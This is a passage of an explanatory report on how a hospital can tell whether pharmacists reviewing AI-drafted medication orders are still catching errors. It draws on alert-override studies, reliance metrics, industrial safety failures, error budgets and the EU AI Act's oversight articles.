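Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were reasonable and few of the kidney overrides were. Multiplying the columns suggests that they wrongly dismissed about 6% of allergy alerts and 69% of kidney alerts. The hospital needed to remove pointless allergy alerts and find out why prescribers were ignoring useful kidney ones, but a manager who had only the override rates would have treated the two as the same problem.

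*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney-related alerts and that only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) were appropriate. The 25 prescribers who overrode alerts most often did so for 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for the others, but the quality of their overrides was only slightly worse. Ranking prescribers by override rate would therefore have been a poor way to find those who needed help.

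Whether an override is appropriate is a judgement, and studies can reach very different answers. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts from the same years as Nanji's study and considered 68.2% appropriate, compared with Nanji's 12%. Its sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most, at hospitals that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Both facts would tend to lower the figure, so much of the gap probably comes from different criteria. Poly and colleagues report that the people judging overrides within each study agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied their criteria consistently. A promise to monitor the patient, one of the most common reasons for an override, may satisfy one set of criteria even if nobody checks whether the monitoring took place.

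Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

### Auditing what reviewers accept

Checking only whether overrides were correct would not tell the medication team whether its AI has improved or its review has weakened, because the share that correct a real mistake falls by about the same amount in either case. In the worked example, that share starts at 82% (80 of 98 overrides). It falls to 68% if the AI's error rate halves and to 69% if the catch rate halves.

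Auditing the drafts that the pharmacists accepted can show whether the AI has improved or the review has weakened, which years of override data could not. About 1.1% of accepted drafts contain a mistake if the AI has improved, and 6.4% if the review has weakened. In a random sample of 200, an auditor would expect to find about two mistakes in the first case and 13 in the second. If the hospital treated six or more mistakes as a sign of weaker review, it would confuse the two cases about 2% of the time.

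Auditing a sample of overrides as well makes it possible to estimate the error rate and catch rate separately. If *O* is the override rate, *p* the share of overrides that were right, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, then:

*e* = *O* × *p* + (1 − *O*) × *q*

*d* = *O* × *p* / *e*

For the weaker review, *O* is 5.8%, *p* is 69% and *q* is 6.4%. The formulas correctly give an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 40%. Because accepted outputs greatly outnumber overrides, the estimate of *d* is sensitive to errors in *q*. The auditor should therefore spend most of their time on accepted outputs.

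*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* provides a clinical precedent, because its researchers judged random samples of both overridden and accepted alerts. Many doctors whom the software recorded as accepting an alert later prescribed the same thing again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. The medication team has the opposite risk, that a pharmacist approves a draft and then phones the ward to correct the dose. The auditor should trace each order through to what the patient received.

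The auditor should not know which drafts the pharmacists accepted, and should work from the patient's record instead of the AI's summary. Otherwise she may repeat the mistake she is supposed to find. An audit of this size will not help with the rarest errors, so the hospital would still need to plant some.

An audit also needs correct answers to check against. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in the public collection that supplied the images. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that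 could be due to chance.

The public labels may have made the AI look more accurate than it was, because the researchers had trained it on labels from the same collection. If a label was wrong and the AI had learned the same mistake, students scored a point for following the AI and lost one for correctly overriding it. The finding on whether students relied on the AI too much or too little also changed with the treatment of indeterminate images. The new labels may not be better, since the panel members often disagreed before they discussed the images, and 27 images make a weaker test than 50. But the study is a good reason for a hospital to let its auditors answer "unclear", and to check whether its conclusions hold when it counts those cases differently.

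### Comparing versions of the AI

Hospitals also know when their AI changes. A new model can alter the error rate overnight, whereas reviewers' attention usually fades over weeks or months. The AI is therefore the more likely cause if overrides drop in the week a new version arrives, while weaker review is more likely if they decline steadily under the same version, unless the orders have become easier.

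Anthropic used similar reasoning about Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, although the company released new models during the period. If more capable models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release. Anthropic suggested that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The smooth growth is weak evidence that better AI doesn't fully explain why users became more willing to let the agent run. It is weak because people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps.

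An update can also improve the AI and weaken review at the same time. If the hospital tells its pharmacists that the new AI makes half as many mistakes, they have a reason to read less carefully from the day of the update.

In a stronger test, the hospital would use both versions for a few weeks, assigning each order to one of them at random without telling the pharmacists which. With the figures from the worked example, the override rates would be 9.8% for the old version and 5.9% for the new one if the pharmacists were as careful as ever, or 5.8% and 3.9% if their catch rate had halved. The old version's error rate has not changed, so a fall in its override rate must come from the reviewers or the orders. The hospital might reasonably object to using the worse version for patients' orders, or the supplier may have withdrawn it. In either case, the hospital can still run every new version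 on a fixed set of past orders whose correct answers it knows. This measures the AI's error rate without involving the reviewers, although the set needs new cases from time to time as prescribing changes.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people work with AI have developed measures of appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Many of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether people were right to do so.

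The more informative measures require a person to decide twice, once before seeing the AI's answer and once after. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain that cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start reveal nothing about reliance, because she might have kept her answer anyway. The disagreements give two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

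relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which she switched to the AI's correct answer / cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which she kept her correct answer / cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, so reporting RAIR alone can make blind acceptance look like skill. The two measures can also change separately. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, describes a study in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

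RSR is the measure the medication team needs most, because it should stay the same when the AI improves and fall when pharmacists start deferring to the AI. Suppose the pharmacists work out 200 orders themselves before seeing the AI's drafts, and repeat this six months later with new orders. Both times, they disagree with the AI on 30 orders. The AI is right on 20 of these and the pharmacists are right on 10.

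| | First test | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's correct answer | 16 of 20 (RAIR 80%) | 19 of 20 (RAIR 95%) |
| Kept their own correct answer | 6 of 10 (RSR 60%) | 3 of 10 (RSR 30%) |
| Followed the AI | 20 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| AI errors accepted | 4 | 7 |

Accuracy has not changed, but the pharmacists now accept almost twice as many of the AI's errors. In the first test, they followed the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, the same number in which it was right, but still made eight mistakes because they sometimes followed it when it was wrong and overrode it when it was right.

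Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two kinds of failure. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her actual score, *B*, with two benchmarks. *R* is the best expected score that anyone could get by choosing between the two answers with the information available, and *R*ᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as she does. This gives:

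reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from failing to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Δ is the difference between *R* and the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher.

If the patients' records contain enough information to settle every disagreement, *R* is 30 in both tests. Always following the AI would score 20, so Δ is 10. In the first test, *R*ᵐ is also 30, so the reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 0.8. In the second, anyone who followed the AI 26 times would have to accept at least six wrong answers, so *R*ᵐ is 24. The reliance loss is 0.6 and the discrimination loss is 0.2. The pharmacists' problem has changed from poor judgement about individual drafts to too much deference overall. Better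 information in the display might have helped with the first problem, but the second requires correcting their beliefs about how often the AI is right.

These measures are harder to use at work than in a laboratory. Working out every order twice would use up much of the time the AI saves, so the hospital could do it only for a sample. Making people commit to an answer first also changes their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing" among the methods that improve reliance, so pharmacists would probably review the sample better than they review ordinary orders. Their first answers may also become less independent of the AI over time. Von Felten and colleagues noticed during their experiment that repeated use of an AI could influence people's answers even before they saw its advice. A pharmacist influenced in this way may independently make the same mistakes as the AI,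 and those cases would count as agreement and drop out of both measures.

The research also provides little evidence about gradual change. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments measured one-off interactions and that 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers. The experiments also mainly tested choices with a fixed right answer, whereas a generated report or program can be partly right.

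*Offloading Score* (2026) tries to measure reliance in that kind of open-ended work. The researchers compared their score with how well people recalled the systems they had built with an AI's help. People who relied more on the AI tended to recall less, but the correlation was only −0.145, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in recall. The best existing measure had a correlation of −0.101. One group relied heavily on the AI and still remembered their systems well, and the researchers concluded that heavy reliance is often appropriate when people use the tool to learn.

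## Whether indicators survive being used

A hospital can use audits and planted errors to detect that its pharmacists' review has weakened, but patients are no safer until somebody acts on the results. Once the results affect people's workload, reputation or pay, though, they have a reason to improve the figures, which is often easier than making the orders safer.

### Warnings at Bhopal

In December 1984, the highly toxic chemical methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Leveson writes that many of the dangers were already on record. An audit two years earlier had found that many safety devices were inadequate or did not work, including alarms, the flare tower and the scrubber meant to clean escaping gas. It had also found leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and an unsafe way of cleaning filters, all of which contributed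 directly to the disaster. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed these faults. A similar accident had killed one person the year before the disaster, but the plant carried on with the same hazardous operation.

The plant was losing money, and the company had ordered cuts. The plant's operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool, but the plant turned the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. The alarm would presumably have kept sounding otherwise, but with the higher threshold it could no longer give early warning of rising temperatures.

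A hospital could make the same mistake without anyone meaning harm. The medication team's threshold for available review time is 80 seconds per order, but its pharmacists have only 72, so the warning already comes up every week. If a manager adds a second ward without adding staff, the available time drops to 36 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 35 seconds would stop the warnings, and it would look like a routine update to an old setting. Someone who does not benefit from stopping the warnings should have to approve such a change.

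### What targets do to the data

A measure tends to become less informative once people treat it as a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Yet setting a target is an obvious way to make people take a measure seriously.

Suppose the hospital is worried about skimming, so it sets its software to block approval until a draft has been open for 60 seconds. The pharmacists have 72,000 seconds a week for 800 routine orders, which need 45 seconds each, and 200 complex ones, which need three minutes each. Under the new rule, the routine orders take 48,000 seconds, which leaves two minutes for each complex order. The riskiest orders lose a third of their review time, even though nobody has cheated. The average review still takes 72 seconds and the fastest reviews are slower, so a manager would probably conclude that the rule had worked.

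The pharmacists could make up the time by opening several drafts at once and reading one while the clock runs on the others. The logs would then show many reviews lasting just over 60 seconds, and nobody could tell from them how long a pharmacist had looked at each draft. English ambulance services produced a similar pattern when the government told them to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes recorded response times that bunched just below eight minutes, and cites an inspectorate's finding that about a third of services had "corrected" their times.

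A quota for overrides would do a different kind of damage. In the earlier example, the pharmacists' override rate fell from 9.8% to 5.8% when their catch rate halved. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drafts if a manager responded by requiring them to return to 9.8%.

| | Starting point | Catch rate halves | Catch rate halves, with a quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 98 | 58 | 98 |
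| Overrides that correct a mistake | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Needless changes to correct drafts | 18 | 18 | 58 |
| Uncaught errors | 20 | 60 | 60 |

A pharmacist who is short of the override quota on a Friday can meet it by rewording an instruction or moving a dose from eight o'clock to nine. The override rate then recovers completely, but three times as many mistakes get through as at the start. An audit of the overrides would expose the problem, because only 41% of them would correct a real mistake, down from 82%. If overrides had fallen because the AI had improved, the quota would push pharmacists to change good drafts, which could introduce new errors.

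Managers can also push the override rate down. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support each job seeker should get. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher up. A low override rate at those offices would not have shown that the algorithm was good or that advisers were careless.

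The EDPS also discusses Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with welfare claims and sent people debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number they issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review. A target for how quickly a hospital pharmacy clears its queue can weaken review in the same way, even if the hospital sets no targets for review itself.

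Counts of safety activities are easier to distort than failure rates. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins points out that safety activities vary in quality as well as quantity, so people can do more of them by doing each one worse. He calls this "managing the measure rather than managing safety". A company can train more workers by shortening the course, and the medication team could complete more re-reads by hurrying them. Managers can do this in good conscience, whereas understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty.

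By that reasoning, the catch rate for planted errors is a better target than minutes or re-reads, because a pharmacist has to find errors to raise it. But whoever chooses the errors can raise the rate by planting more that are easy to spot, so a manager who will be judged on it should not choose them.

### Safety measures and pay

Spills and other losses of containment at BP's Texas City refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, the year before the explosion there. Their number was a critical measure of the risk of a major accident, but according to Hopkins it did not matter to BP, and it played no part in bonuses, although another safety measure did affect pay.

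At one BP site, safety determined only 10% of the bonus that most of the workforce received, compared with 50% for cutting costs. BP measured safety by recordable injuries. The site's injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 it improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. Three people died at the site that year, but the injury rate did not include deaths.

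The bonuses rewarded progress on the wrong hazard. The Baker panel recommended that a significant share of pay, for managers and other workers, depend on process safety. Hopkins supported the idea, partly because a bonus also works as praise, but urged extreme care with measures of activity. If a team falls behind on its re-reads, the first response should be to find out why. Cutting the pay of a short-staffed team would only encourage it to do the re-reads badly.

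He also wanted each senior manager's reward to depend on something that manager controls, which need not be a number. A personnel manager may have no influence over gas leaks but can make sure safety-critical jobs are filled. At the hospital, whoever sets the pharmacy's budget and rota decides how long reviewers have for each order. Rewarding that person for providing enough time would be fairer than rewarding the pharmacists for their catch rate.

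It's hard to know how much of Texas City's low injury rate came from safer work and how much from unreported injuries. *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) separated the two at a large construction site in the United States by comparing the official injury logs of 38 contractors with medical data from the site's shared insurance programme. The contractors had reported 3.11 injuries per 100 workers and left out another 10.90 that they should have reported. Companies whose employees saw little commitment to safety left out 81% of reportable injuries, compared with 47% at companies with a good safety climate. The official figures were therefore least reliable for the companies where a regulator most needed them. The study did not test whether bonuses caused the underreporting.

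The medication team's count of wrong doses caught at the bedside would be vulnerable in the same way, because it depends on nurses filing reports. If the pharmacists' bonus rose when the count fell, a friendly nurse might phone the pharmacy to correct the dose instead of filing a report. The count would fall, and the hospital would lose one of its few records of dangerous errors that got past review.

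### Monitoring the people who review

Most of the data in the review logs also tracks individuals' work. The software that calculates the team's average can show that one pharmacist spent nine seconds on an order at 3 a.m. and then left her screen for 20 minutes. She may reasonably consider this surveillance, whatever the hospital intends, and expect the figures to come up at her next appraisal.

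Research on workplace monitoring gives her some support. Ravid and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. They also found that it was associated with more stress. Workers' attitudes were better when the monitoring was open and less invasive. These studies cover monitoring of job performance in general, so a safety programme that pharmacists had helped to design might do better.

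The more serious harm to safety is that staff become less candid. A count of batch approvals means little until the pharmacists explain why they made them. If a pharmacist admits that she approved 40 orders unread because she was alone and two wards were phoning, the hospital learns something important about its staffing, but she is unlikely to admit it to a manager who might discipline her. Fear can also change the decisions themselves. The EDPS argues that people can only really control a system if they do not fear consequences for overriding it.

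Reporting results for the whole team is the usual compromise, but it gives a team of two little privacy, because anyone with the rota can work out who was on shift. It also discards the personal baselines needed to interpret review times. The software could instead compare each reviewer with her own baseline and report only how many have slipped, pooled across several hospitals so that the number does not identify anyone.

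Airlines faced the same problem with flight data. Their programmes typically remove the pilots' names, and only a small group can find out who was flying. That group often includes someone from the pilots' union, who can ask the crew what happened without involving their manager. A pharmacist from another hospital could talk to the medication team in the same way, and the team's own hospital could keep review times and planted-error scores out of appraisals.

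The protection can't be absolute. If a pharmacist approves 300 orders in one night without opening any of them, someone has to step in, and a hospital that had promised never to look would have to break its promise. Under US aviation rules, the regulator generally does not use data from approved flight data programmes to punish airlines or pilots, with a narrow exception for criminal and deliberate acts. The hospital should write down its own exceptions before it starts monitoring, because staff would stop trusting it if it added one after a bad night.

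### Deciding in advance when to stop

Warnings tend to come when stopping is expensive, as at Davis-Besse, so while the figures are still good, the hospital should agree on a threshold and what it will do if they cross it.

Suppose the pharmacists normally catch 90% of planted errors and the hospital plants ten a week. The hospital could agree that if they miss nine or more of the 40 errors planted in a four-week period, doctors will write half of the orders themselves until someone has found the cause. If the catch rate is still 90%, chance alone will trigger this rule about once in five years. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the rule will trigger in about 89% of periods, but if it has fallen to 80%, the rule will trigger in only about 41%. A rule that triggered more easily would detect more of these smaller falls but also cause more false alarms, and people can discuss that trade-off calmly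 in advance.

The rule also needs a named person who can carry it out without asking permission from anyone who would lose out. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Formal power may not be enough either. The EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in which people overseeing AI recommendations on hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The person who can switch off the AI drafts should therefore not be the manager whose budget depends on them.

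That person will sometimes be right to dismiss an alarm, but each time she should record the figure, her reason and a date for checking whether the reason held up. Dismissing one alarm because of a flu outbreak is sensible. If the record shows that she has dismissed eight of the last ten because the week was busy, either the threshold is wrong or the team is permanently short of staff. Changes to thresholds belong in the same record, since raising an alarm's limit has the same effect as dismissing every alarm below the new limit.

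Software companies have a well-developed version of such a rule, called an error budget. Google popularised it as part of site reliability engineering, its approach to keeping large online services running. A company first decides how reliable a service must be, for example that 99.9% of requests must succeed over four weeks. If the service receives ten million requests in that time, its budget is 10,000 failures. Developers may release new features, which often cause failures, as long as some of the budget remains.

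Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes an example policy for when the error budget runs out. The team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Disagreements go to the chief technology officer. The policy describes the halt as permission to concentrate on reliability and explicitly not as a punishment, which gives developers less reason to hide failures. The prospect of a halt also gives them a reason to be careful before the budget runs out, because they want to release features.

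There is little public evidence on whether companies obey their error budgets. Most accounts come from companies that promote the method, and a release that went ahead during a freeze would rarely become public. Even the example policy leaves room for argument, because it lets a team keep working on features if, for instance, a company-wide network problem used up the budget. A company can also relax the target, which makes sense if users never needed 99.9% but can be a way to avoid a freeze. Error budgets are therefore a good model for writing a rule, but they are weaker evidence that people will follow one under pressure.

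Error budgets also suit online services better than hospitals. A service can count its failed requests automatically, and most users can try again. The medication team sees only the errors that somebody catches, and no hospital would set an allowance for overdoses. The hospital would have to base its budget on a safer substitute, such as planted errors that go undetected or minor mistakes that an audit finds in approved orders.

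### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It sets separate duties for providers, which develop or supply a system, and deployers, such as a hospital that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Software that drafts medication orders would probably count as a medical device, which would put it in the later group.

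The table summarises *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 72*, using the text that the European Commission publishes.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14. Human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its outputs and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
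| 26. Use | Deployer | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; suspend its use if it may present a risk; keep its logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 72. Monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance and continuing compliance throughout its lifetime | August 2026 |

The postponement did not cover Article 72, but the article can have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements apply. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

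None of the three articles requires anyone to measure how good the oversight is. A hospital has to appoint competent reviewers, but it does not have to find out how many errors they catch. The best legal argument for measuring it combines Articles 14 and 72. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and under Article 72, the provider must keep evaluating whether the system complies. A provider probably could not do that for long without data on whether reviewers notice mistakes. But a provider could also read Article 14 as a design requirement, and argue that it complies by showing that the override button still works.

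The EDPS paper explains why that reading would protect people poorly. It lists assumptions about oversight that are often false, including that reviewers have the authority to disagree with a system, that they know when to intervene, and that a decision is not automated if a person approves it. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The paper offers no legal interpretation and mainly recommends better conditions for reviewers, such as enough time and information, which a hospital could provide and still not know its catch rate.

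Paperwork would not reveal weak review either. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, advises deployers that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It says they need a named reviewer, decision authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is close to what a working response needs, but it leaves open whether the trigger depends on anything that would reveal weak review.

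A hospital that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum will also underestimate a long decline. If review time falls by 1% a week, the hospital will never see a drop of more than about 23%, however long the decline lasts. It could avoid this by keeping a summary of its baseline after deleting the individual records, which would also be easier to defend to the pharmacists than keeping the records longer.

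More detailed rules may come from technical standards, since the Act presumes that systems that meet them comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it concerns providers' quality management. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers for catch rates from planted errors or audits, although the Act does not require it to.
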